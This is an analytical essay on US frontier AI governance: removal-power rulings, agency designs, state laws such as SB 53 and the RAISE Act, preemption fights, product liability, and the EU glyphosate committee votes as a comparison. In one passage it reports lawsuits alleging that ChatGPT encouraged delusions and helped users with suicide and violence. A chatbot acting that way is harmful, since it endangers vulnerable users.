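Caruso (2026) defends the ruling in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm. Caruso argues that unelected officials could set policy, bring cases and judge them "with no meaningful check on their power", and that they were often not the neutral experts they were supposed to be. Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey, whose job the removal limits protected, was a former congressman who seems to have got the post through party loyalty and had close links to lumber companies the FTC had investigated.

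In NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, Slaughter says her firing threatened commissioners' ability to work free of political considerations and corrupt schemes. Gorsuch, from the other side, says a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but not a new rule from a second and a prosecution by a third as well. Frontier developers are unusually exposed to such pressure because they may depend on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when they sell shares, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for some of their power supply, and the Pentagon as a customer.

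Voters can best hold a president accountable when they see both a decision and its effects before the next election. They would quickly notice an order that switches off a popular model, but not a decision to ignore a weakness that causes a disaster six years later. A second-term president also never faces voters again. These are good reasons to keep some distance between the White House and whoever measures the danger, but not to let experts decide how much danger to accept.

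### What Congress could still build

| Design | Can the president fire its heads at will? | Could it order a developer to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission without removal protection | Yes | Yes |
| Commission with fixed terms and bipartisan seats | Yes | Yes, while it has enough members to vote |
| Expert body that only advises or investigates | Probably not, if Congress protects them | No |
| Office inside Congress | No | No |
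| Body modelled on the Federal Reserve | Almost certainly | Yes |

A commission without removal protection is the design most likely to survive a court challenge. Congress could still bind it by writing the standard into the statute and requiring public rules, stated reasons, a hearing and judicial review. A president could fire a commissioner who refused to sign an order, but a judge could still throw the order out if it lacked reasons. Anthropic had none of those safeguards in June. Custom might also give commissioners a little protection. The SEC's statute never contained a removal clause, yet its members were treated as protected for decades. A president can quickly end such a custom, however.

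Fixed terms are still lawful, but only as a maximum, because the president can now remove members sooner. Madison proposed something similar in 1789, a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The rulings also leave requirements for bipartisan membership in place, but the president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Congress could require a quorum that includes both parties, so that a president who fired them would leave the commission unable to act. No court has tested that idea, and it could backfire, because a president who wanted no AI regulation would welcome a commission that couldn't act. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members.

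An expert body that only investigates has a better chance of independence. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as an aid to legislation. Such a body could test models, examine accidents and publish what it found. It probably couldn't sue a developer that refused to cooperate, because the Court regards lawsuits as executive power, so it would need the Justice Department's help to enforce a subpoena. Making the body's findings binding would also put its independence at risk. If a failed test automatically kept a model off the market, the testers would be regulating, and the president could claim the right to fire them.

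Even this design is less secure than it looks. Sotomayor's list of agencies the ruling may transform includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and issues no fines. The staff matter as much as the board, because they do the testing. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court did not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but made room for arguments that the president may remove them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". The administration had already moved tens of thousands of posts into a category with weaker job protection in 2026. A government scientist would have to consider the risk of removal before reporting that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

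Congress could keep the testers out of the president's control by putting them in its own branch, as it does with the Congressional Budget Office. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority cut off its funding. A similar office could tell members what a model can do without relying on Commerce or the company. It could not give orders, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The line between advising Congress and carrying out the laws can be unclear when an office does both. Trump also removed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress but writes regulations. The Supreme Court has let her stay while she fights the case.

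A new AI agency modeled on the Federal Reserve would almost certainly fail in court, although it would be the most attractive option for anyone who wants a regulator with long terms, its own income and real power. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court will look for a founding-era precedent when it considers other agencies, and no eighteenth-century body supervised anything like a frontier model. If Congress gave the job to the Federal Reserve itself, it would invite a new lawsuit and put the Fed's independence in setting interest rates at risk. *Cook* protected the governors because of their role in monetary policy, and Jones Day points out that the Court has not settled how much other executive power they may hold.

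Roberts also left open the possibility of a specialist court like the Tax Court, whose judges Congress protects from removal at will. Neither ruling decided whether that protection is valid. An AI court with short deadlines and judges who hold security clearances could hear a challenge to an order like the one against Fable 5 while the order was still in force. It would rule on whether officials had followed the statute, so its usefulness would depend on what Congress wrote in that statute.

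## Congress without a statute, and the states that legislated first

By early December 2026 Congress had not put any safety duty on the developers of frontier models. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the government had to act quickly on AI but was in many ways "starting from scratch" (Jalonick, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*, 2023). In February 2026 the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

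California and New York passed their own frontier AI laws. Much of the argument in Washington since 2025 has been about whether to block those laws.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main budget bill by one vote, with a clause to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that no company, especially a small one, could follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents pointed out that the clause would suspend state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

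Budget bills can avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold only if their contents affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

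The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and others who wanted the moratorium voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But the vote showed that hardly any senator would publicly defend blocking the states while Congress had no alternative to offer. Trump then asked Congress to include a similar block in the annual defence bill, but Republicans left it out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

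### California and New York

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it judged models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for a framework, which they delivered in June 2025.

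Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The state senate passed it 37–0 (California State Assembly, 2025). In July, Wiener added transparency rules based on the experts' report. Before the final votes in September, legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits and limited the heaviest duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, 265 days after Wiener introduced it and 600 days after he introduced SB 1047.

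SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The large ones must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The large companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarise their risk assessments. All covered companies must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The law protects whistleblowers and bars false statements about catastrophic risk.

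Assembly staff called this "a very light-touch approach". A company must state its thresholds and follow its own framework, but the state doesn't set the thresholds. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025).

New York's legislature went further at first. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and both chambers passed it in June. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

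Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments, enacted in March 2026, replaced most of the text with rules modelled on SB 53, cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 sets, and created an oversight office within its financial regulator.

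| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

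New York removed the only clause in either law that would have limited the risk itself. Companies could have argued at length about what "unreasonable" meant, and Hochul had a fair reason to want New York's rules to match California's. But without the clause, companies in both states still choose how much risk to accept. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face the heaviest duties, so the laws depend mainly on publicity and on companies not wanting to be caught lying.

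Both states can revise their laws faster than Congress can pass one. SB 53 directs a California state department to recommend updates every year (Governor Newsom's office, 2025). On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state and an emergency shutdown power, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The legislature has yet to act on them. Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

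### What order 14365 can and cannot do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate vote. It gave the attorney general 30 days to form a litigation task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter truthful answers or force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Commerce also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state rules.

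A president's instruction to his own staff does not by itself override state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties do. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a president could not order state courts to obey an international court's ruling when no statute or self-executing treaty made the ruling binding on them. An agency can override state law by regulation, but only within a power that Congress has given it. The D.C. Circuit applied that limit to the FCC in 2019, when it refused to let the agency block state internet rules in an area where the agency had disclaimed its own authority to regulate.

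There are exceptions in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had signed with European governments. No such agreement covers what SB 53 makes companies publish, which would weaken any argument by government lawyers that frontier AI is just as much a matter of foreign policy.

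The government's broadest theory is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and judges have long inferred from this that states may not favour their own businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even when Congress has not acted. The argument for AI is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training applies nationwide in effect, and no company could comply if Texas demanded the opposite.

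The argument that state laws unduly burden interstate trade would be strong against conflicting state rules on training, but it is weak against a duty to publish a document. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the pigs were raised in other states and the law changed farming there. Justice Gorsuch wrote that voters, not judges, should usually weigh a cost in dollars against a moral benefit. The same reasoning would apply to weighing the burden of a developer's paperwork against a small chance of a catastrophe. Congress could also end the argument by permitting states to burden interstate trade, though it would have to do so in very clear words.

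Courts have said little so far. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued that the law compelled speech and seized trade secrets. xAI also sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, citing Trump's order, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. Neither case was about a frontier safety law.

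The funding conditions have a separate problem. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) the Supreme Court held that even Congress may not threaten a state's existing funds so heavily that the state has no real choice. A president has less power over grants than Congress. In 2018 a federal appeals court stopped Trump from withholding grants, without authorisation from Congress, from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The broadband condition looks worse still under Justice Jackson's test from the steel seizure case, because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike out almost the same bargain, broadband money in return for no AI laws. One chamber's vote is not a statute, but Truman also lost partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants.

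The order may still discourage states from legislating. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, call this "managed federalism", in which states formally keep their authority but legislators hesitate to use it. In Utah, a Republican's bill on AI safety and transparency won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading AI media stalled after the order. Ko and Stroud base the Arizona account on their own participation in the talks and acknowledge that the order may be only part of the reason.

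Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois and California have continued to legislate since. This may be because the threat has more effect on Republican legislators, who suffer politically for defying Trump, and on states that need the broadband money. If so, the order has had the least effect on the states whose laws the administration most objected to.

### The bills in Congress

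On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the law it wanted Congress to pass. It left consumer protection, fraud and child safety to the states but asked Congress to override state laws on how companies develop models, and it opposed a new federal AI regulator. Ko and Stroud think the gentler tone changed little, because the December order stayed in force.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would trade federal safety rules for preemption of state laws. The Great American AI Act would require transparency, incident reports and independent checks, and would ban state laws about developing models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)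 warned that the ban could displace the three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of the preemption.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with the developer's size and include outside audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The same day, other members of Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down.

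Senators took up the subject more seriously in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the resignation was a large part of the motive for talks between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their older bill to create a federal programme to test advanced models.

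None of this came to a vote before the midterm elections. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies instead.

Democrats won both chambers in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three overrides stronger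 state laws, which is the biggest change since June. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

Neither chamber has passed any of them, and bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In a letter about the contest for Senate leader, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) estimated that Democrats would likely hold up to 56 seats. They would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and at least eleven to override a veto. Trump stays in office until January 2029, so he is likely to have a large say in any statute before then. A lobbyist for the companies might reasonably expect preemption to return as a condition of his signature.

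### Juries and the risk-utility test

In a product liability case, a court often has to decide whether a risk was worth taking, which a judge isn't supposed to ask when reviewing an agency's decision. Someone who was hurt sues the manufacturer under state law and argues that the product's design was defective. If no statute sets the acceptable level of risk, a judge and jury set it for that product, after the harm has happened.

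Most American states use some version of the risk-utility test. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, adopted an influential version in the 1990s. Under that version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Judge Learned Hand had expressed the underlying idea as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) times the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

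Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $30 million a year in computing and in business lost when the model refuses harmless requests. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $2 billion of harm. If the safeguard halves that chance, it prevents an expected $20 million of harm a year, and leaving it out is reasonable. If the chance was 4%, halving it prevents an expected $40 million, and the developer should have added it. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the probabilities for a frontier model within a factor of two. The test still requires a developer to explain what a safer design would have cost.

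It also limits the defence that a model is no riskier than its competitors. Hand had held in 1932 that a tugboat owner could be liable for having no working radio, even though few tugs carried one, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Under that rule, matching a rival's safeguards is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it.

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

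A claim that OpenAI misled parents depends mostly on what it told them, while a claim that ChatGPT is badly designed depends on the tradeoffs of a stricter design. A chatbot that ended every conversation about death would have prevented some of the harm, but it would also have abandoned grieving people and the users who most need to talk. A court would have to ask whether OpenAI could have built something in between, such as a model that detects a crisis and brings in a human, and how that would have affected everyone else. OpenAI could try to show that a stricter design hurts more people than it helps.

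Some judges will let juries hear such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The defendants settled the case before trial.

These suits need no new statute, and they let plaintiffs force a company to hand over internal documents that SB 53 does not require it to publish. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter, Justice Antonin Scalia gave a good reason for doubting juries. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", he wrote, because the patients who benefited from it are not in court. For that reason among others, the Court read a federal statute as barring most such suits over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had specifically approved.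 Congress could likewise bar most suits over approved frontier models if it created a regulator with a meaningful approval process.

Liability also works poorly for the worst cases. A company that causes $500 billion of damage will go bankrupt long before it has paid in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that outcome. The first lawsuits would also come after the catastrophe. Liability seems to work much better for frequent, smaller harms like the ones in the October complaints, where courts see many cases and companies can learn from each verdict.

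### Is it for Congress to decide?

The lawyers Alan Raul and Kevin Frazier are among those who argue that Congress should decide which risks of frontier AI to accept, because the consequences reach people in every state. Californians elected the legislators who wrote SB 53, but people in Ohio, who had no vote, use the same models. Congress can weigh a delay to a cancer drug against a greater risk of a cyberattack on behalf of everyone who would face either. It can also hear classified evidence, pay for a testing body and bind the next president.

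If the question of frontier AI's risks is too important for California to decide, it is also too important for a president to decide through a private letter from the commerce secretary. Congress can decide it only by passing a law. Until it does, blocking state laws would return the decision to the companies, so the 99–1 vote against blocking them makes sense even for a senator who would prefer a single national rule.

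The usual objection to relying on Congress is that it is too slow. Since Schumer's speech in June 2023, one state has vetoed a frontier bill, commissioned a report, passed a second bill and begun work on a stronger version. Congress does legislate after a shock, and Solender points to the large bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But a legislature that acts mainly after disasters is badly suited to a risk whose first disaster might be very large.

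Other critics say that members don't understand the technology. Several senators want to fix this with a new committee. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI, and Elissa Slotkin would model hers on the atomic energy committee of 1946. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants a joint committee, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Members would learn more on such a committee, but they could also grow too close to the industry, as members of the atomic energy committee did. Lack of expertise seems the easier problem to solve, since California's legislators are not engineers either and worked from a report by experts.

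Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, has a more cynical objection. He wrote that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it" because technology executives help write the rules and fund the politicians, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Some evidence supports this. After the RAISE Act passed, a political fund backed by the AI industry planned to spend millions of dollars to keep Bores, the act's author, out of Congress. Massie wants a president and cabinet who would break the cycle, but companies can lobby them too. Industry groups also lobbied Hochul, who left New York without the act's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

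## How EU committees decide a disputed risk: the glyphosate votes

When Congress can't agree on a rule for AI, the choice stays with the companies, the states or the president. The European Union has a written rule that if its member governments can't agree on whether to accept certain risks, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The best-known example is glyphosate, a weedkiller that the governments have voted on repeatedly since 2016, mostly without reaching a decision.

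### Two kinds of delegation

The directly elected European Parliament makes EU laws together with the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote. They leave many details to the Commission. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) provides two ways to do this, and the EU's AI Act uses both.

Under Article 290, the Commission can adopt a delegated act, which amends or supplements the non-essential parts of a law. The act normally takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within a deadline, often two or three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can usually revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

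Article 291 lets the Commission adopt implementing acts, which apply a law uniformly across the EU without changing it. Approving one pesticide under the general pesticide law is a typical case. Member states supervise these acts through committees of their own officials, a system called comitology. Parliament and the Council can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds its powers. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it. In 2016 the Commission adopted 137 delegated acts and 1,494 implementing acts.

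### The examination procedure

On health, safety and the environment, the committees normally use the examination procedure in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). A Commission official submits the draft and chairs the committee but does not vote. The opinion is favourable if a qualified majority supports the draft, which takes at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. An unfavourable opinion needs the same majority against the draft. Any other result counts as no opinion.

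If a committee gives no opinion on a health measure, the Commission can amend the measure and try again, or send it to an appeal committee. The same governments vote there under the same majority rule, usually through more senior officials.

| Opinion | First committee, on a health measure | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt the draft |
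| Unfavourable | Commission may amend or appeal | Commission may not adopt the draft |
| None | Commission may amend or appeal | Commission may adopt the draft |

A law can also let the Commission act first in an urgent case and consult the committee within 14 days. The measure then lasts up to six months, unless the law sets another limit, and the Commission must repeal it if the committee's opinion is unfavourable. Under the American bill H.R. 3908, an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, whereas an urgent EU measure stays in force if the governments can't agree.

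### One minister's vote in 2017

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The EU's food safety and chemicals agencies examined the evidence and disagreed with that classification. The EU's approval of glyphosate was due to expire in December 2017. The Commission had earlier wanted a much longer renewal, but it now proposed five years.

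On 9 November 2017 the first committee gave no opinion. The appeal committee met on 27 November. According to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017), the chair added wording on amateur users and biodiversity at one government's request, and three governments that had abstained because they wanted a longer renewal accepted five years as a compromise. The draft passed with votes from governments representing 65.71% of the EU population, 0.71 points above the threshold.

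Germany, with about 16% of the EU's population, had also moved from abstaining to voting yes. Its agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, supported the renewal although the environment minister, from the other coalition party, opposed it. Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked Schmidt. Without Germany's vote, support would have been about 50% and the decision would have passed to the Commission.

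### Two votes and no opinion in 2023

The manufacturers applied for another renewal in December 2019. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly made the first assessment and proposed renewing the approval. The chemicals agency concluded in May 2022 that glyphosate did not meet the EU's criteria for a carcinogen. The food safety agency did not finish its review until July 2023, partly because a public consultation produced so much new material. The Commission extended the old approval by a year to cover the delay, again without a qualified majority, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reported.

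The Commission then proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for ten years. In the first vote, on 13 October 2023, 18 governments supported the draft, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote*. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg opposed it, while Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Malta and the Netherlands abstained. In the appeal committee on 16 November, Italy switched from supporting the draft to abstaining, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *I very much regret this*, and no other government changed its vote.

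| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Population behind the yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2017, first committee | 14 | 9 | 5 | about 37% | No opinion |
| 27 November 2017, appeal committee | 18 | 9 | 1 | 65.71% | Favourable |
| 13 October 2023, first committee | 18 | 3 | 6 | 55.03% | No opinion |
| 16 November 2023, appeal committee | 17 | 3 | 7 | about 42% | No opinion |

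The countries voting against the draft had 32% of the EU's population in 2017 and only about 3% in 2023, yet the 2017 draft passed and the 2023 draft did not.

This is because the 65% is a share of the whole EU population, not just of the countries that vote yes or no. Germany has about 18.6% of the population and France about 15.2%. If both abstain, the other 25 countries have 66.2% between them. A blocking group needs at least four countries, so the draft then fails if two or more others, with over 1.2% in total, also abstain or vote no. Austria alone has 2%. In October 2023, a yes from either Germany or France would have been enough. In November, after Italy's switch, the draft needed a yes from two of Germany, France and Italy.

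The abstainers couldn't have rejected the draft by voting no, either. In October the six abstainers and three opponents were nine countries with 45% of the population, far short of what a rejection requires. For a government in that position, an abstention has the same legal effect as a no and is easier to defend to both farmers and environmentalists at home. In Germany, abstaining was also the custom when coalition partners disagreed, as the Greens and the liberal FDP did over glyphosate.

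After the November vote, the European Commission said in *Commission Daily News* (2023) that it was "now obliged to adopt a decision" before the approval expired on 15 December. On 28 November it renewed the approval until 15 December 2033. Parliament's environment committee had rejected an objection to the renewal in October, by 40 votes to 38 with six abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament Environment Committee does not oppose proposed 10-year renewal of glyphosate*. The Commission could have renewed the approval even if Parliament had objected.

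### Genetically modified crops

For genetically modified (GM) crops, "no opinion" became the normal outcome. The food safety agency assesses each crop, the Commission drafts an authorisation and the governments vote. By 2017 no draft had ever won a qualified majority for or against, and the appeal committee had always deadlocked too. In 2018, 12 drafts on health and consumer policy reached the appeal committee, according to a Commission report reproduced by Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The committee gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11.

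A vote can end in deadlock even when most governments are opposed. In February 2014, in a Council vote under older rules, 19 of the then 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow a maize called 1507. Five supported it and four, including Germany, abstained. The 19 opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The company had applied in 2001, and the Commission could have approved the maize but held back. In 2015 Parliament and the Council let each country ban the growing of approved GM crops on its own territory, and most did.

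### The reform that stalled

In September 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that governments could not decide on glyphosate and were forcing the Commission to do it. He promised to change the rules "because that is not democracy". On 14 February 2017 the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee. Abstentions would no longer count, as long as more than half of the member states voted for or against. The EU would publish how each government voted. The Commission could also call a second meeting of ministers, or ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

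The change in counting would have produced a favourable opinion in November 2023, when 20 governments voted yes or no and the 17 that voted yes had about 93% of those countries' population. It would also have made the 2014 maize vote a rejection, because the 19 opponents had about 68% of the population of the 24 countries that took a side.

A later Commission report, also on Parltrack, described the proposal as "currently blocked" in negotiations between the EU's institutions. The governments still voted on glyphosate in 2023 under the 2011 rules. The deadlock isn't surprising, since the reform needed the consent of the Council, which is made up of the governments that would have lost the option of abstaining quietly.

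A court has since made the votes a little less secret. In March 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission should have told the environmental group ClientEarth what positions governments took in closed meetings on another pesticide, cypermethrin, according to E&E News' *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*.

### The court challenges

Private parties can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly, because the treaty requires it to affect them directly and, in most cases, individually. The Brussels region tried to overturn the 2017 renewal, but in December 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed its case without ruling on the merits, as Genetic Literacy Project's *EU Court of Justice tosses Brussels lawsuit seeking to ban glyphosate weedkiller* (2020) reported. Environmental groups can instead ask the Commission to review its own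 decision and, if it refuses, sue over the refusal.

Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that campaigns for bees, used this route against the one-year extension of 2022. It won in the General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025) on 19 November 2025, almost two years after the extension had ended. An American court might well have dismissed the case as moot by then, as one probably would have done with the Fable order. According to the foundation's press release, APA-OTS's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission may not extend approvals automatically and has to check whether the manufacturers caused the delay. The ruling changed nothing in practice. In July 2026 the Commission replied that the ten-year renewal had made a new review unnecessary, and on 16 September Aurelia sued it for failing to act.

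The ten-year renewal faces several court challenges. Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe and five partner groups sued after the Commission refused them a review in June 2024. Bayer, which sells glyphosate, joined the case on the Commission's side, according to PAN Europe's *Bayer joins EU Commission to defend glyphosate in EU Court*. Aurelia has also sued. The General Court heard a further case, from French groups, in spring 2026. Those groups were still waiting for a judgment on 30 October, 26 months after filing, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

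The challengers have one useful precedent, the cypermethrin case. The Court of Justice held that if the food safety agency has raised critical concerns about a substance, the Commission must explain in detail why it is renewing the approval, according to PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*. But the agency identified no critical concerns about glyphosate, so the challengers will probably have to attack the scientific assessment itself, to which judges usually defer more.

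### Who answers for the decision

The best defence of the system is that someone makes a decision, based on a published record. Without a decision by 15 December 2023, glyphosate would have become illegal across the EU, although only three governments had voted for that. The Commission followed two scientific agencies and published its reasons, which Lutnick did not do in his letter to Anthropic. Many more governments supported the draft renewal than opposed it. The 2011 regulation contains a promise that on sensitive subjects the Commission will try not to go against a predominant position in the appeal committee. In 2023 the committee had no predominant position against renewal.

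Governments that dislike the result can still restrict products at home, because the EU approves only the active substance and each country authorises the products that contain it. Germany's agriculture minister said he regretted the renewal and expected to take glyphosate off the German market, but Germany restricted it instead of banning it.

Critics reply that science cannot settle the whole question, and the Commission's own reasons support them. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023), the European Commission acknowledged that the food safety agency could not finish assessing the residues in crops that follow a treated one, and that there was no agreed method for measuring indirect harm to biodiversity. It left national authorities to pay "particular attention" to both. How long to tolerate such gaps is a political judgment, and the ten-year approval period was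 a compromise. Two assessments had found no reason to refuse approval, so a different result soon seemed unlikely, but new research might still find a reason.

France and the Netherlands helped write the assessment that recommended renewal, then abstained twice. The Commission put the same ten-year text to both committees, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. A concession that won over only France would not have been enough, since it would have raised support in November only to about 57%. In 2017, though, the chair had offered changes and won the vote. When the Commission and governments know that it can adopt its draft after a deadlock, it has less reason to bargain and they have less reason to take a side.

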